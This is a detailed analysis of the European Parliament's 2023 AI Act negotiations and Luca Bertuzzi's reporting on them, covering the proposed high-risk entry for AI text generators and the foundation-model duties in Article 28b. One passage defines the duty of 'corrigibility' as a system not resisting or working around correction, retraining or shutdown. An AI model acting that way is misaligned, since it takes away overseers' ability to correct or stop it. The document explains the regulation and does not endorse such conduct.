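# Luca Bertuzzi's reporting on ChatGPT and the European Parliament's AI Act negotiations, early 2023

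## The AI Act before ChatGPT and how Bertuzzi covered it

The AI Act is the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed it in April 2021, and lawmakers signed it in June 2024. *Artificial intelligence act* (Madiega, 2024), a briefing for members of the European Parliament (MEPs), described it as the first binding law in the world to cover AI in general.

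The American company OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, about halfway between those two dates. The Council of the EU, which represents national governments, had nearly finished its version of the bill. The elected Parliament was still working on its own, and MEPs spent the first half of 2023 deciding what to do about a product that the Commission's draft barely covered. Much of what outsiders learned about those talks at the time came from Luca Bertuzzi, technology editor at the Brussels news site Euractiv.

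### Duties that depend on a purpose

The Commission's proposal sorted AI systems by intended use. It would ban a few uses outright, such as social scoring by public authorities. Companies could sell systems for a longer list of high-risk uses only after meeting strict requirements on matters such as risk management, data governance and human oversight. All other systems faced light duties or none. *Regulators are coming for OpenAI—but slowly* (Meyer, 2023) pointed out that the proposal mentioned chatbots only once, to say that they would need "minimum transparency obligations".

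The list of high-risk uses sits in Annex III of the bill. It has eight areas: biometric identification, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and the courts. Under each heading come particular uses, such as sorting job applications or scoring someone's creditworthiness. (AI that works as a safety component in toys or machinery is high-risk by a separate route.)

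Whether a system falls under Annex III depends on its "intended purpose". *EU will struggle to keep AI rules up to date* (2023), published by MLex, a news service that covers regulation, quotes the definition, under which the purpose is whatever the provider specifies in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The provider is the company that puts the system on the market under its own name.

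This works well enough for a firm that sells software for ranking job applicants. The firm states the purpose in its brochure, Annex III lists recruitment, and the firm has to comply before its first sale. But a recruiter can paste forty CVs into ChatGPT and ask for a ranking, and the next user can ask for a limerick. OpenAI has declared neither purpose, so under the 2021 text nothing about ChatGPT places it under Annex III. *ChatGPT and the AI Act* (2023), an essay on the site of the Dutch research programme AlgoSoc, argues that a law that measures risk use by use is too limited to deal with a single model that writes film reviews and poems, grades school essays and judges résumés.

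Thierry Breton, then the EU's industry commissioner, said of ChatGPT at a parliamentary hearing on 2 March 2023: "We're not going to regulate this, because it's a specific application." He added that there would be another one tomorrow, and that existing law already dealt with how such companies obtain their data. Breton was right that ChatGPT was one product among many to come. But his questions about data belonged to the EU's data protection law, as MLex noted, and they left open how the AI Act should treat a system with no declared purpose. The computer scientist Stuart Russell made a better case against haste at a Parliament event five days later. He warned that a law which keeps adapting to the latest fad "will be outdated immediately", which is a reason to write general rules rather than none.

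### The Council's Article 4b

National governments had been arguing about general-purpose AI since 2021, and their first answer was to exempt it. The Slovenian presidency circulated the Council of the EU's draft *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) a year and a day before ChatGPT came out. Under the draft, a general-purpose system had no intended purpose in the law's sense, so selling or using one would trigger no duties.

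By the end of 2022 the governments had changed their minds. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) defines a general-purpose AI system as one that its provider intends to perform "generally applicable functions", such as image and speech recognition, question answering and translation. The definition includes open-source software. The member states' ambassadors approved this text on 18 November 2022, twelve days before ChatGPT's release, so ChatGPT did not prompt the Council's rules. Ministers adopted the text on 6 December.

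Those rules are in Article 4b, which applies to general-purpose systems that may serve as high-risk systems or as parts of them. Because these systems lack an intended purpose, the Council read the term as possible high-risk use. The provider would have to meet the high-risk requirements, check its own compliance through an internal procedure, keep its technical documentation for ten years, and give companies building high-risk products the information they need to comply.

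The Council left most of the content of the high-risk requirements for later, though. They would apply only once the Commission had adopted an implementing act, a binding rule that fills in the detail of a law. The Commission would have up to 18 months after the Act entered into force to do this, and it could adapt the requirements to what was technically feasible and how the market had changed.

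Article 4c exempted a provider from Article 4b if its instructions explicitly excluded all high-risk uses. The exclusion had to be in good faith, and it did not count if the provider had "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused". That condition looks hard to meet for a chatbot open to the general public, but the Council left that decision to whoever would enforce the law.

Dragoș Tudorache, one of the two MEPs leading Parliament's work, accused the governments of putting off the decision. The Council chose an implementing act because national governments would vote on the draft and, in its own words, "keep the final say", so MLex was not quite right to describe the arrangement as letting the Commission make rules "unilaterally". Parliament has no such vote, which may explain some of Tudorache's irritation. Meyer reported that other critics found the definition too vague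 and the legal liabilities too heavy for open-source projects. Unlike the Council, Parliament wrote its requirements into the law itself, and the Council of the EU (2023) was still trying to bridge that difference in a note to delegations late in 2023.

### How Parliament arrives at a position

Parliament and the Council have equal standing in making a law of this kind, and both must approve the same text. Each needs its own position before they can negotiate.

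In Parliament, the AI Act went to two committees, one for the internal market and one for civil liberties. Each named a rapporteur, the MEP who steers a bill. They were Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat, and Tudorache, a Romanian liberal. The other political groups appointed shadow rapporteurs to negotiate for them. MEPs then tabled more than 3,000 amendments, according to *MEPs release compromise amendments to AI Act*, a news item from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

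Voting on 3,000 amendments one at a time would not produce a coherent law, so the co-rapporteurs draft compromise amendments, which replace the rival versions of an article with a single text meant to win over several groups. The first draft gives the co-rapporteurs' own view. The shadow rapporteurs object, staff rework the wording in technical meetings, MEPs settle the remaining disagreements in political meetings, and a revised text is circulated. Agence Europe's *MEPs hold more meetings to reach common position on artificial intelligence legislation* (2023) reported that MEPs had discussed 14 sets of compromise amendments by 22 March 2023.

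Once the groups have a deal, the committees vote on it, and then the full Parliament votes in plenary. The plenary vote sets Parliament's negotiating mandate rather than passing the law. Parliament's negotiators take that mandate into the trilogue, the closed-door talks with the Council and the Commission.

### Bertuzzi's sources

Parliament publishes the amendments that MEPs table and the text that the plenary adopts. The compromise drafts in between reached the public mostly through leaks, and Bertuzzi reported on these drafts. He had joined Euractiv as an editor in April 2021, the month of the Commission's proposal, according to Talking Biz News (2024). He ran a team of four reporters in Brussels, Paris and Berlin, according to MLex's *Luca Bertuzzi*. In June 2024 he moved to MLex to cover AI, and Roush (2026), in *MLex's Bertuzzi departing for Euronews*, reported that he was leaving to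 become chief political correspondent at the broadcaster Euronews. When MLex hired him, its managing editor for Europe praised him as "consistently ahead of the competition" on the AI Act. That praise came from his new employer, but Geist, who hosts a Canadian podcast on technology law, also introduced him as the man widely regarded as the leading source on the negotiations.

Bertuzzi's (2023) article of 28 February, *AI Act: MEPs extend ban on social scoring, reduce AI Office role*, is typical of his coverage. It goes topic by topic through a large batch of revised compromises, which the co-rapporteurs had shared the previous Friday and Euractiv had obtained, and covers the margin notes as well as the text. For example, he reported that the co-rapporteurs had deleted a requirement for developers to verify that they had obtained their training data legally. This requirement would have affected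 models like the one behind ChatGPT. According to a margin note, the preamble would instead include some wording on intellectual property and data protection.

Euractiv's main articles on the file between February and the end of April 2023 were these:

- **Week of 6 February:** *AI Act: EU Parliament's crunch time on high-risk categorisation, prohibited practices*, on a new draft of Annex III that included an entry for AI-generated text.
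- **Week of 13 February:** *AI Act: All the open political questions in the European Parliament*, on the agenda for a long negotiating session that week.
- **28 February:** *AI Act: MEPs extend ban on social scoring, reduce AI Office role*, on the revised compromises.
- **Mid-March:** a report on the co-rapporteurs' first proposal for general-purpose AI, which Meyer relayed on 15 March.
- **Mid-April:** *AI Act: EU Parliament walking fine line on banned practices*, on the political meeting of 13 April.
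- **Before 19 April:** *AI Act: European Parliament headed for key committee vote at end of April*, on a timetable that soon collapsed.
- **20 April:** Euractiv's *AI Act: MEPs close in on rules for general purpose AI, foundation models* (2023), on a new draft that treated the two separately.
- **End of April:** Euractiv's *MEPs seal the deal on Artificial Intelligence Act*, on the political agreement of 27 April.

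Bertuzzi's byline is on the 28 February article, and Aleksandr Tiulkanov credits him with the "crunch time" piece in the newsletter article *No, the EU is not regulating AI by outrage*. The others circulate in copies that carry only Euractiv's name, so they are credited here to the outlet.

A leaked draft is good evidence of what a text said on a given day, and other people could sometimes check the wording. *A Preview into the European Parliament's Position on the EU's AI Act*, on the legal blog Inside Privacy, quoted a compromise draft of 15 February 2023 directly. Tiulkanov's case is more telling because he started without the text. He had two accounts of the proposal on AI-generated text and trusted Bertuzzi's because it kept an exception that the other writer had dropped. He later found amendments on Parliament's website that closely matched Bertuzzi's description. These were the amendments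 MEPs had originally tabled, not the leaked compromise, so they were indirect evidence that Bertuzzi's paraphrase was accurate.

A draft is much weaker evidence that anyone has agreed to it. A compromise amendment is an offer, and the next version may withdraw it. The wording also doesn't show why it changed. Bertuzzi made informed guesses and marked them as such, writing that a planned EU AI Office had shrunk "possibly" because of a lack of resources and that an inconsistency elsewhere was "likely" the result of political bargaining.

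Unnamed officials are a further problem because readers cannot tell what they stand to gain. After the April agreement, a Parliament official told Euractiv that "all groups will have to support the compromise". The same article reported that the centre-right European People's Party might still try to change the ban on biometric identification. On 10 May, the day before the committee vote, Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) called the compromise rickety. The official may have described the bargain accurately, but with more confidence than it deserved.

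### The delay and the votes

Early in 2023, the plan was for the committees to vote by the end of March and the plenary between 17 and 20 April, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a client note from the law firm Bird & Bird. The session of 15 February ended without an overall agreement, and the committee vote was postponed to 26 April.

The vote then slipped again. The co-rapporteurs had called a political meeting for Wednesday 19 April to confirm a deal, but it became a technical discussion of how to treat general-purpose AI, and the vote planned for 26 April did not take place. A revised text circulated the next day. Euractiv blamed the "meteoric rise of ChatGPT" for the delays. Wodecki (2023), in *EU AI Act Passes Key Vote, Adds Rules for Foundation Models*, mainly blamed the dispute over biometric identification and mentioned generative AI second. Both disputes continued until shortly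 before the deal of 27 April. The final bargaining included biometrics, and the centre-right accepted a wider ban on identification software after the other groups had dropped a proposed ban on AI that monitors private communications.

The two committees adopted the text on 11 May by 84 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's press release that day, *AI Act*. Tudorache presented the text to the full Parliament on 13 June. MEPs voted the next day, with 499 in favour, 28 against and 93 abstaining, according to the Parliament's summary, *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The file then went back to the committees for the trilogue, where negotiators reached a political agreement on 8 December 2023.

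## The proposal to classify AI text generators as high-risk

On 6 February 2023 the co-rapporteurs circulated a new version of Annex III, according to Competition Policy International's *EU Parliament Considers Amendments To AI Act*. The new version widened the biometrics heading to cover apps such as Lensa, which generates avatars from people's faces, and included a heading for AI-generated text.

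Bertuzzi described that heading in his "crunch time" article for Euractiv, which *No, the EU is not regulating AI by outrage* quotes: "A residual category was introduced to cover generative AI systems like ChatGPT." AI-generated text that someone might mistake for human writing would fall into this category unless a human reviewed it and a person or organisation was legally liable for it.

Other outlets shortened Bertuzzi's account. IAPP's *EU Parliament considers compromise amendments to AI Act* reported that AI text that could pass for human work would be high-risk, but left out the exception. Within a week, people were arguing about a plan to make all chatbots high-risk, which Bertuzzi had not described.

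### The wording in 2022

The category was almost ten months old by then. It first appeared as Amendment 297 in the co-rapporteurs' *Draft Report on the proposal for a regulation of the European Parliament* (Benifei and Tudorache, 2022), dated 20 April 2022, seven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Amendment 297 would have added a ninth heading to Annex III, numbered 8a and called "Other applications". Its first entry covered AI systems intended to generate "complex text content" from "limited human input", where the result "would falsely appear to a person to be human-generated and authentic". The examples were news and opinion pieces, scientific articles, scripts and novels. A second entry covered deepfakes, meaning fabricated audio or video of real people, and neither entry had exceptions.

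In a statement at the end of the draft report, the co-rapporteurs argued that deepfakes and what they called "AI authors" should meet the high-risk requirements as well as the transparency rules because of their "potential for deception". They added that a high-risk label did not signal disapproval, and that compliance would make such systems more likely to succeed in Europe. They do not seem to have disagreed about the proposal, since they described the draft as containing the points on which they could easily agree.

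They did differ over exceptions. In June 2022 each of them, with colleagues, tabled a new version of the entry. The website Parltrack, which collects MEPs' amendments, has the text of both:

- **Amendment 3237, from Tudorache and colleagues,** exempts systems "used exclusively for content that undergoes human review", provided that a person or company established in the EU is liable for the publication or holds editorial responsibility for it. The wording is in Parltrack's *Activities of Dragoş TUDORACHE related to 2021/0106(COD)*.
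- **Amendment 3238, from Benifei and colleagues,** makes an exception where the text is part of "an evidently artistic, creative or fictional and analogous work". The wording is in Parltrack's *Activities of Brando BENIFEI related to 2021/0106(COD)*.

Aleksandr Tiulkanov's search for these amendments helped to corroborate Bertuzzi's reporting. He prints both texts, but at one point he gives Benifei's version the same number as the other, 3237. Parltrack lists the correct numbers.

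Tudorache's amendment has an exception for artistic work, but only for deepfakes. He presumably left it out for text on purpose. Bertuzzi's summary of the February compromise mentions human review and legal liability but not art, so the co-rapporteurs had apparently settled on Tudorache's exception.

### Whether ChatGPT prompted it

Bertuzzi's phrase "introduced to cover" is therefore only partly right. The February compromise text was new, and the drafters very likely had ChatGPT in mind. Putting the entry into a compromise also gave it more weight than it had as an amendment. But they had written the category for another reason, before ChatGPT existed. The drafts don't show whether ChatGPT was why they kept it or only why journalists noticed it.

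Later accounts made the entry look even newer. Natali Helberger and Nicholas Diakopoulos called it a "last-minute addition" in their *Internet Policy Review* essay *ChatGPT and the AI Act*. The Japan Times (2023) wrote in late April that generative AI had not featured prominently in lawmakers' plans as recently as February. It cited the Commission's 2021 proposal, where references to AI-generated content were mostly about deepfakes. This was accurate for the Commission's text but not for Parliament's, which had dealt with machine-written articles since April 2022.

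Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, makes a similar point about general-purpose AI as a whole. He argues that ChatGPT made the gap in the Act "politically impossible to ignore" rather than revealing it. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that had warned about the gap in August 2021, so he has an interest in telling the story this way, but the dates of the amendments support his account.

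### Three cases

It is easier to see what the three wordings would have done by trying them on particular uses.

The amendments classify systems rather than texts, and the high-risk requirements fall mainly on the provider, which for ChatGPT is OpenAI. Bertuzzi's simpler summary implies that the rules would not affect someone who asks ChatGPT for an opinion article, rewrites half of it and publishes it under her own name, because she has reviewed the text and is liable for it.

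Under the April 2022 wording, whether ChatGPT is high-risk depends on whether OpenAI intended it for writing articles that pass as human work. One could argue that it did, because it offers the chatbot for every kind of writing. One could also argue that OpenAI has declared no such purpose, in which case the entry doesn't cover ChatGPT, for the same reason that the rest of Annex III doesn't. Benifei's exception makes no difference, since an opinion article isn't evidently artistic or fictional.

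The word "exclusively" in Tudorache's exception keeps it from covering a careful ChatGPT user, though it seems written for her. A newspaper's in-house drafting tool might be used only for text that an editor checks, but people also use ChatGPT for text that nobody checks. The exception would help OpenAI only if regulators treated each customer's use as a separate system, and the amendment doesn't require that.

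A website that publishes machine-written news with nobody checking it is a much easier case. News articles are the first example in all three versions. The owner may well be liable for what the site publishes, but Tudorache also required human review. A company selling software for such sites would therefore be selling a high-risk system, unless every article carried a notice that a machine had written it. With the notice, the text would no longer "falsely" appear to be human. This is a weakness in the proposal. If a one-line label is enough to remove the deception, a duty to label would achieve most of the proposal's aim without the risk management and technical documentation that high-risk status requires.

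Amendment 297 mentions novels by name, so software for writing novels that pass as human work would have faced the same requirements as software that helps judges apply the law. Benifei's exception would avoid this, because a novel is evidently fiction whoever wrote it. His version would therefore, oddly, list novels and scripts as examples while exempting nearly all of them. Tudorache's exception depends on editing, so it would cover a tool used by a publishing house whose editors read every manuscript, but not one used by a self-publisher who uploads fifty unread novels a month.

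### "Regulating by outrage"

The best-known attack on the proposal came on 13 February. Grady (2023), writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, accused the EU of "hitting the panic button" and called the new entry sloppy. In his headline, he wrote that the EU was regulating by outrage.

Grady mainly argued that a single high-risk label would be disproportionate, because a chatbot can write recipes, poems and summaries, and the risk varies greatly between them. He wrote that it is fine for a machine to invent content for a novel, but not for a scientific journal. Misinformation and toxic content worried him, but he preferred to leave them to laws such as the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms and search engines. He also expected the cost of compliance to limit tools that people could use for free at the time.

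He named five products that the amendment would affect: Grammarly, which corrects text; Prose Media, for marketing copy; Speechmate, for speeches; GitHub Copilot, which writes computer code; and Bloomberg's Brief Analyzer, which litigators use for summaries. Most of these are poor examples. Grammarly works on text that a person has already written, which is hard to describe as "limited human input". Computer code is unlike the articles and novels that the amendment lists, and a lawyer who runs a brief through an analyser knows that software wrote the summary. Speechmate and Prose Media are better examples, because audiences may well assume that a person wrote the speech or the advertisement.

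Tiulkanov began his reply by pointing out that Grady had not mentioned any exceptions. Citing the text of the 2022 amendments, he argued that ChatGPT and Grammarly were "obviously out of scope". ChatGPT shows its output to the person who asked for it and doesn't publish anything. That person knows the text comes from a chatbot and decides what to do with it. Tiulkanov regarded it as a separate matter if she then passed the text off as her own. He also pointed to the Council's version of the Act, which would exempt a system from the high-risk rules if its output was "purely accessory" to a human decision.

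Tiulkanov was right about the exception, and right to look for the text, but "obviously" is too strong. The test in the amendments is whether text would falsely appear human to "a person", who need not be the one typing the prompt. The examples suggest that this person is a reader, since people write news articles and novels for readers. His argument from human review conflicts with the word "exclusively". The Council's exemption was not in Parliament's text, so it could have protected ChatGPT only if it had survived the later negotiations.

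Tiulkanov had a better objection, which Grady had missed. The Act would let the Commission add new uses to Annex III, but only within its eight existing areas. A ninth area called "Other applications" would have no obvious limits. Tiulkanov granted that this would let the EU respond quickly to a new danger, but it would also let the Commission extend the strictest part of the law to almost anything without going back to Parliament and the Council. Companies could not know in advance whether they would be covered.

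The dates count against Grady's point about outrage, since nobody was outraged about ChatGPT in April 2022. His complaint about proportion doesn't depend on the dates, though. Benifei, one of the two sponsors, made an exception for creative work, which suggests he had seen part of the problem eight months earlier.

### Too broad and too narrow

Politico reported on 3 March 2023 that right-leaning groups in Parliament were also sceptical. The European Conservative's summary of the report attributed the criticism mostly to centre-right MEPs, who said the entry would class dozens of harmless activities as risky. According to the summary, the co-rapporteurs wanted to limit the use of such systems for large disinformation campaigns.

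Mark Brakel, the Future of Life Institute's director of policy, had the opposite complaint. He said it was "not great to just put text-making systems on the high-risk list" when other general-purpose systems presented risks too. Both criticisms can be true, because an entry based on the kind of output will include a great deal of harmless text and miss dangerous systems that produce something else.

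Helberger and Diakopoulos went further in their essay of 16 February. They objected to any attempt to sort general-purpose systems into high-risk and other uses, because the user decides what the system is for, not the provider. They saw two options for the law. It could wait until someone puts the system to a high-risk use, but they argued that this would be too late, because any bias or privacy violation in the model would already have spread into the many products built on it, and the provider would have had little reason to prevent it. Or it could treat every such system as high-risk because someone might use it that way, which would risk serious over-regulation.

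Helberger and Diakopoulos instead proposed a "general-risk category" with duties written for this kind of system, much as the Act already had separate transparency rules for chatbots and deepfakes. The high-risk rules cover whether training data are complete, accurate and free of bias. Under their proposal, the law would also cover whether the developer had taken the data fairly, since developers use people's work on a huge scale without their knowledge, permission or payment. Providers of very large models would have to regularly monitor and reduce risks to society, as the largest online platforms already must under the Digital Services Act. Regulators would also examine the terms of use, in which companies such as OpenAI were already defining their own risk categories.

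They also doubted that deception was the main danger. A person who relies on ChatGPT's legal advice knows that a machine wrote it, but can still be harmed if the advice is wrong. None of the three amendments would have addressed that case. This seems to me the most damaging criticism of the entry, because it applies even if the drafting is perfect.

### The text of June 2023

The position that Parliament adopted on 14 June 2023, published in the EU's Official Journal (European Parliament, 2024), leaves out the entry. None of its 32 amendments to Annex III mentions text generators, and the entry on deepfakes is gone too. The position does include other additions from the co-rapporteurs' 2022 draft, such as systems that help to decide who can have health or life insurance and systems that sort emergency calls.

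The new opening sentence of Annex III refers to "points 1 to 8a", but the amendments contain no separate point 8a. The reference may be left over from the old heading, "Other applications", or may just be a loose way of citing the first item under point 8.

Another entry on the high-risk list covered part of the concern about disinformation. Parliament classified systems intended to influence elections or voting behaviour as high-risk, except for tools whose output voters never see directly. Software built to write persuasive messages to voters could fall under that entry even if every message were labelled as AI-generated, because the entry depends on the software's declared purpose, not on whether the text seems human.

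For generative AI in general, MEPs chose separate duties for foundation model providers, including labelling generated content, as Fortune's *Europe's A.I. Act enters the final stretch* (2023) reported on the day of the vote.

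## How foundation models were defined and Article 28b was drafted

Those duties began as a proposal on general-purpose AI, which Benifei and Tudorache presented on 14 March 2023, the day OpenAI released GPT-4. Euractiv reported the details, and Meyer relayed them the next day. Under the proposal, companies such as OpenAI would have to submit to external audits of a system's performance, predictability, safety and interpretability (how well people can work out why it gives a particular answer). They would also have to check their training data for bias and document any risks they could not mitigate.

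Parliament kept most of this in the position it adopted three months later, but the duties now applied to "foundation models" and outside scrutiny had become optional.

### From general-purpose AI to foundation models

The March proposal defined general-purpose AI mainly by how a developer builds it. The system had to be "trained on broad data at scale", designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. The Council had defined the term by function, so its version could cover a program that only translates. The co-rapporteurs' definition would probably exclude such a program because it has only one kind of output, however much text its developer trained it on.

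The next month's draft, *Compromise proposal on General purpose AI systems/value chain*, leaked in a file dated 14 April. It has the same definition, with the word "distinctive" added before "tasks", but applies it to a "foundational model". Researchers at Stanford University had coined "foundation model" in 2021 with a very similar definition, so the drafters had apparently borrowed the wording before the name.

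The drafters hadn't finished the renaming. The title and the annex on registration still mention general-purpose AI systems, which the draft doesn't define. One clause of Article 28 has two commas with nothing between them, where Parliament's June text has the words "including a general purpose AI system".

This fits Euractiv's 20 April report, based on a newer text, that MEPs would distinguish foundation models from general-purpose AI and regulate foundation models more strictly. The distinction was probably less than a week old then.

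The June text defines a general-purpose AI system as one that people can use in, and adapt to, many applications it was not specifically designed for. It keeps the April definition of a foundation model. According to its preamble, developers can reuse one foundation model in countless products, some with a specific purpose and some without. GPT-4 is therefore a foundation model, and ChatGPT is a general-purpose system built on it. Article 28b applies to OpenAI as the developer of GPT-4.

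Euractiv's report on the 27 April deal blurred this distinction by treating foundation models as one kind of general-purpose AI and giving ChatGPT as an example. That description fits the April draft better, because the draft still defined a foundational model as a kind of AI system. The Official Journal text also mixes the two terms. It defines a foundation model as "an AI system model", presumably because a drafter added "model" without deleting "system".

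Neither text set a minimum size for a foundation model. The April draft defined "large training runs" as the production of powerful models using computing resources "above a very high threshold". The planned EU AI Office would set that threshold, keep a record of known runs and report annually on the development and spread of foundation models. But no duty in Article 28b depended on the threshold, so a small laboratory with a general model would have had the same duties as OpenAI.

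### The duties in the April draft

The April draft put the developers' duties in a new Article 28b. A developer had to comply before releasing a model, whether it sold the model on its own, built it into a product, ran it as an online service or gave it away as open source.

The first duty required developers to identify and reduce the risks they could reasonably foresee, whether to people's health, safety and rights or to democracy, the rule of law and the environment. They had to do this before and throughout development, "with the involvement of independent experts", and document any remaining risks. The "reasonably foreseeable" standard is demanding for a model with no fixed purpose, because the developer has to consider uses that its customers haven't invented yet.

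Under the data governance duty, developers could use only datasets whose sources they had examined for suitability and bias. They also had to take steps against any bias they found.

A model also had to have "appropriate levels" of performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility, safety and cybersecurity throughout its life. Developers had to show this through extensive testing, documented analysis and evaluations involving independent experts.

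"Corrigibility" is a term from AI safety research. A corrigible system doesn't resist or work around people's attempts to correct it, retrain it or switch it off. The draft doesn't define the word, so a regulator could also take it to mean only that the developer can fix the model's faults. Under that reading, a company could comply by showing that it can retrain a model that gives bad medical advice. Under the research definition, it would have to show what the model does when someone tries to shut it down, and regulators had no accepted test for that in 2023.

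The draft's paperwork requirements were more conventional. Developers had to write technical documentation and instructions that let downstream providers meet their own obligations, and keep the documentation available to national authorities for ten years. They also needed a quality management system (internal procedures for ensuring and recording compliance), though the draft allowed them to experiment with how they met this requirement.

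They also had to register each model in an EU database. The entry had to describe the model's data sources, computing power and training time, capabilities and limitations, and results on benchmarks and in internal and external tests. Developers also had to explain why they had not mitigated each remaining risk.

A developer that offered its model through an API, which lets other companies' software send requests to the model, had to keep helping those companies for as long as the service ran. It could avoid this by handing over the model with enough information about its data and development, or by restricting the service so that customers could comply without help.

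The last and most unusual duty required developers to run "know your business customer" checks, a phrase adapted from banking, where firms must verify who their clients are. Before a downstream provider could use the model, the developer had to collect its contact details, a copy of an identity document, any trade register number, and a signed promise to use the model lawfully. This list closely resembles what online marketplaces must collect from traders under the Digital Services Act. After release, the developer had to check random samples of customers, compare their intended and actual uses, watch for public incidents, and report serious ones to the national authority.

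OpenAI could have done this, since its business customers already needed accounts. It is hard to see how anyone could have done it for a model that strangers download from a public website. Article 28b explicitly covered open-source models, so this paragraph might have stopped companies building products from downloading them anonymously.

### Extra duties for generative AI

The April draft defines generative AI as foundational models specifically intended to produce content such as "complex text, images, audio, or video", autonomously or from "limited human input". The drafters reused "complex text" and "limited human input" from Amendment 297, the co-rapporteurs' 2022 proposal to make text generators high-risk, but applied them to a different set of duties.

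These three duties required developers to follow the Act's transparency rules in Article 52, build in safeguards against illegal content, and "document and disclose" their use of copyrighted training data.

The copyright rule attracted the most attention. *Behind EU lawmakers' challenge to rein in ChatGPT and generative AI*, a Reuters article by Coulter and Mukherjee published just after the deal, describes how a small group of MEPs worked out the new rules in 11 days. According to four people present at the meetings, Tudorache and Benifei proposed the disclosure rule on 17 April.

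If the date on the leaked file is right, the rule already existed on Friday 14 April. The co-rapporteurs may well have written it before the weekend and proposed it to their colleagues on Monday 17 April. The four sources could then be right about the meeting, and only the impression that the idea was new that day would be wrong.

The figure of 11 days is more misleading, because it matches the period from 17 to 27 April and leaves out the month of drafting since the March proposal. The argument over training data dated back at least to February, when Bertuzzi reported that the co-rapporteurs had dropped a requirement for developers to verify that they had obtained their data legally.

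MEPs changed their minds about generative AI earlier than the Reuters article suggests. In February, Tudorache told Coulter and Mukherjee that it was "not going to be covered" in depth. By mid-March, he was proposing audits for GPT-4.

Axel Voss, a conservative MEP, wanted companies to get permission from rights holders before using their work. His colleagues rejected this as too restrictive. They settled on requiring companies to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary of the use of training data protected under copyright law". Inside Privacy (2023) quotes this wording from the committee text of 11 May. The text requires less than Reuters's paraphrase, which said companies would have to disclose any copyrighted material they had used.

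How much weaker depends on what "sufficiently detailed" means, which Article 28b doesn't explain. Copyright in the EU arises as soon as someone creates an original work, so it covers a large share of any dataset taken from the web, and a full list could run to billions of items. A novelist could use a summary that named a particular collection of pirated novels to look for her own, but one that only mentioned "books" would be useless to her. At most, the rule would have helped her find out about the copying. The preamble left copyright law unchanged, so a court would still have had to decide whether the copying was legal.

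Euractiv reported that the only significant last-minute change to the deal on general-purpose AI concerned generative models, which developers would have to design in line with EU law and fundamental rights, including freedom of expression. In the adopted text, the reference to fundamental rights limits the existing duty on illegal content rather than creating a new duty to respect free speech. Developers must train their models with adequate safeguards against content that breaches EU law, but "without prejudice to" fundamental rights, including freedom of expression. Making a chatbot refuse every political question would conflict with this wording.

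The drafters also replaced "illegal content" with content "in breach of Union law". Read literally, the new wording is narrower, because much defamation law, for example, is national.

The transparency duty also became narrower. The April draft refers to all of Article 52, while the June text refers only to its first paragraph, which covers telling people that they are dealing with an AI system. Under the preamble, developers should also make clear that a machine generated the content. A notice in ChatGPT's window would satisfy the first paragraph, but it would not appear with text that someone copied elsewhere.

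One change made the duties broader. In June they also applied to companies that specialise someone else's foundation model into a generative product.

### What Parliament changed by June

| | 14 March proposal | 14 April draft | 14 June position |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Term defined by broad data, general output and adaptability** | General-purpose AI | Foundational model | Foundation model |
| **Outside scrutiny** | External audits | Independent experts required | Independent experts as one possible method |
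| **Customer identity checks** | Not reported | Required | None |
| **Energy use** | Not reported | No specific duty | Reduce it and make it measurable |
| **Unlawful output** | Not reported | Safeguards against illegal content | Safeguards against breaches of EU law, without prejudice to free expression |
| **Copyrighted training data** | Not reported | Document and disclose its use | Publish a summary of its use |

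The duties on data governance, documentation, quality management and registration remained almost unchanged, as did the list of qualities, including corrigibility, which was still undefined. Inside Privacy's summary of the committee text mentions performance, predictability, safety and cybersecurity, but not interpretability and corrigibility, the two qualities a company would find hardest to demonstrate.

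The April text required developers to involve independent experts. The June text required them to use "appropriate methods such as" involving experts, so a company could argue that its own testing was enough. The reason given in the preamble is that few people had the expertise to assess these models and methods for outside audits were still being developed. The preamble also notes that the industry was developing its own techniques, such as red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses.

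The reason is fair, but it better supports postponing the requirement than making it optional. Under Parliament's new energy duty, developers would have to reduce their models' use of energy and resources, but only after the relevant technical standards were published. MEPs could have postponed the independent evaluation requirement in the same way.

The customer checks disappeared from Article 28b, along with the duty to report serious incidents. The drafts don't show why. The trouble with open-source models may have been one reason, because the June text exempts most free and open-source AI components from the Act but explicitly covers foundation models. The duty to keep helping API customers moved to the preamble, which guides how courts read a law but doesn't create obligations by itself.

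The preamble also states that these duties "do not amount to considering foundation models as high risk AI systems". Svenja Hahn, a German liberal MEP, told Coulter and Mukherjee that some people inside and outside Parliament had called for banning ChatGPT or classifying it as high-risk, and praised the compromise as "innovation-friendly" for avoiding this. Even so, developers of foundation models would have had to manage risks, govern their data, write technical documentation and register, much like providers of high-risk systems. They would mainly have been exempt from the formal conformity assessment and the rules on human oversight, which are hard to apply to a model before anyone has decided what to use it for.

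### How developers measured up in June 2023

The day after the plenary vote, four researchers at Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models published *Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act?* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023), which compared the duties in Parliament's text with what companies were already doing. They found 22 requirements for foundation model providers and chose 12 that they could check from public information: three on data, two on computing resources, four on the model itself and three on deployment.

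They graded ten providers on their flagship models, giving each provider 0 to 4 points per requirement, for a maximum of 48. Because the Act gives no scoring rules, they wrote their own. The two lead authors graded separately and agreed fairly well (a Cohen's kappa of 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). All four authors then settled the final scores together.

No provider came close to 48. Tech Brew (2023) reported these totals:

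- **BLOOM** (Hugging Face and the BigScience project): 36
- **PaLM 2** (Google): 27
- **GPT-4** (OpenAI): 25
- **LLaMA** (Meta): 21

Three companies scored below a quarter of the maximum: AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Anthropic.

Most providers did badly on copyrighted data, energy and computing, risk mitigation, and testing. Few disclosed anything about the copyright status of their training data. Many listed risks, but relatively few described what they had done about them. None explained why any remaining risks could not be mitigated, although registration would have required this explanation.

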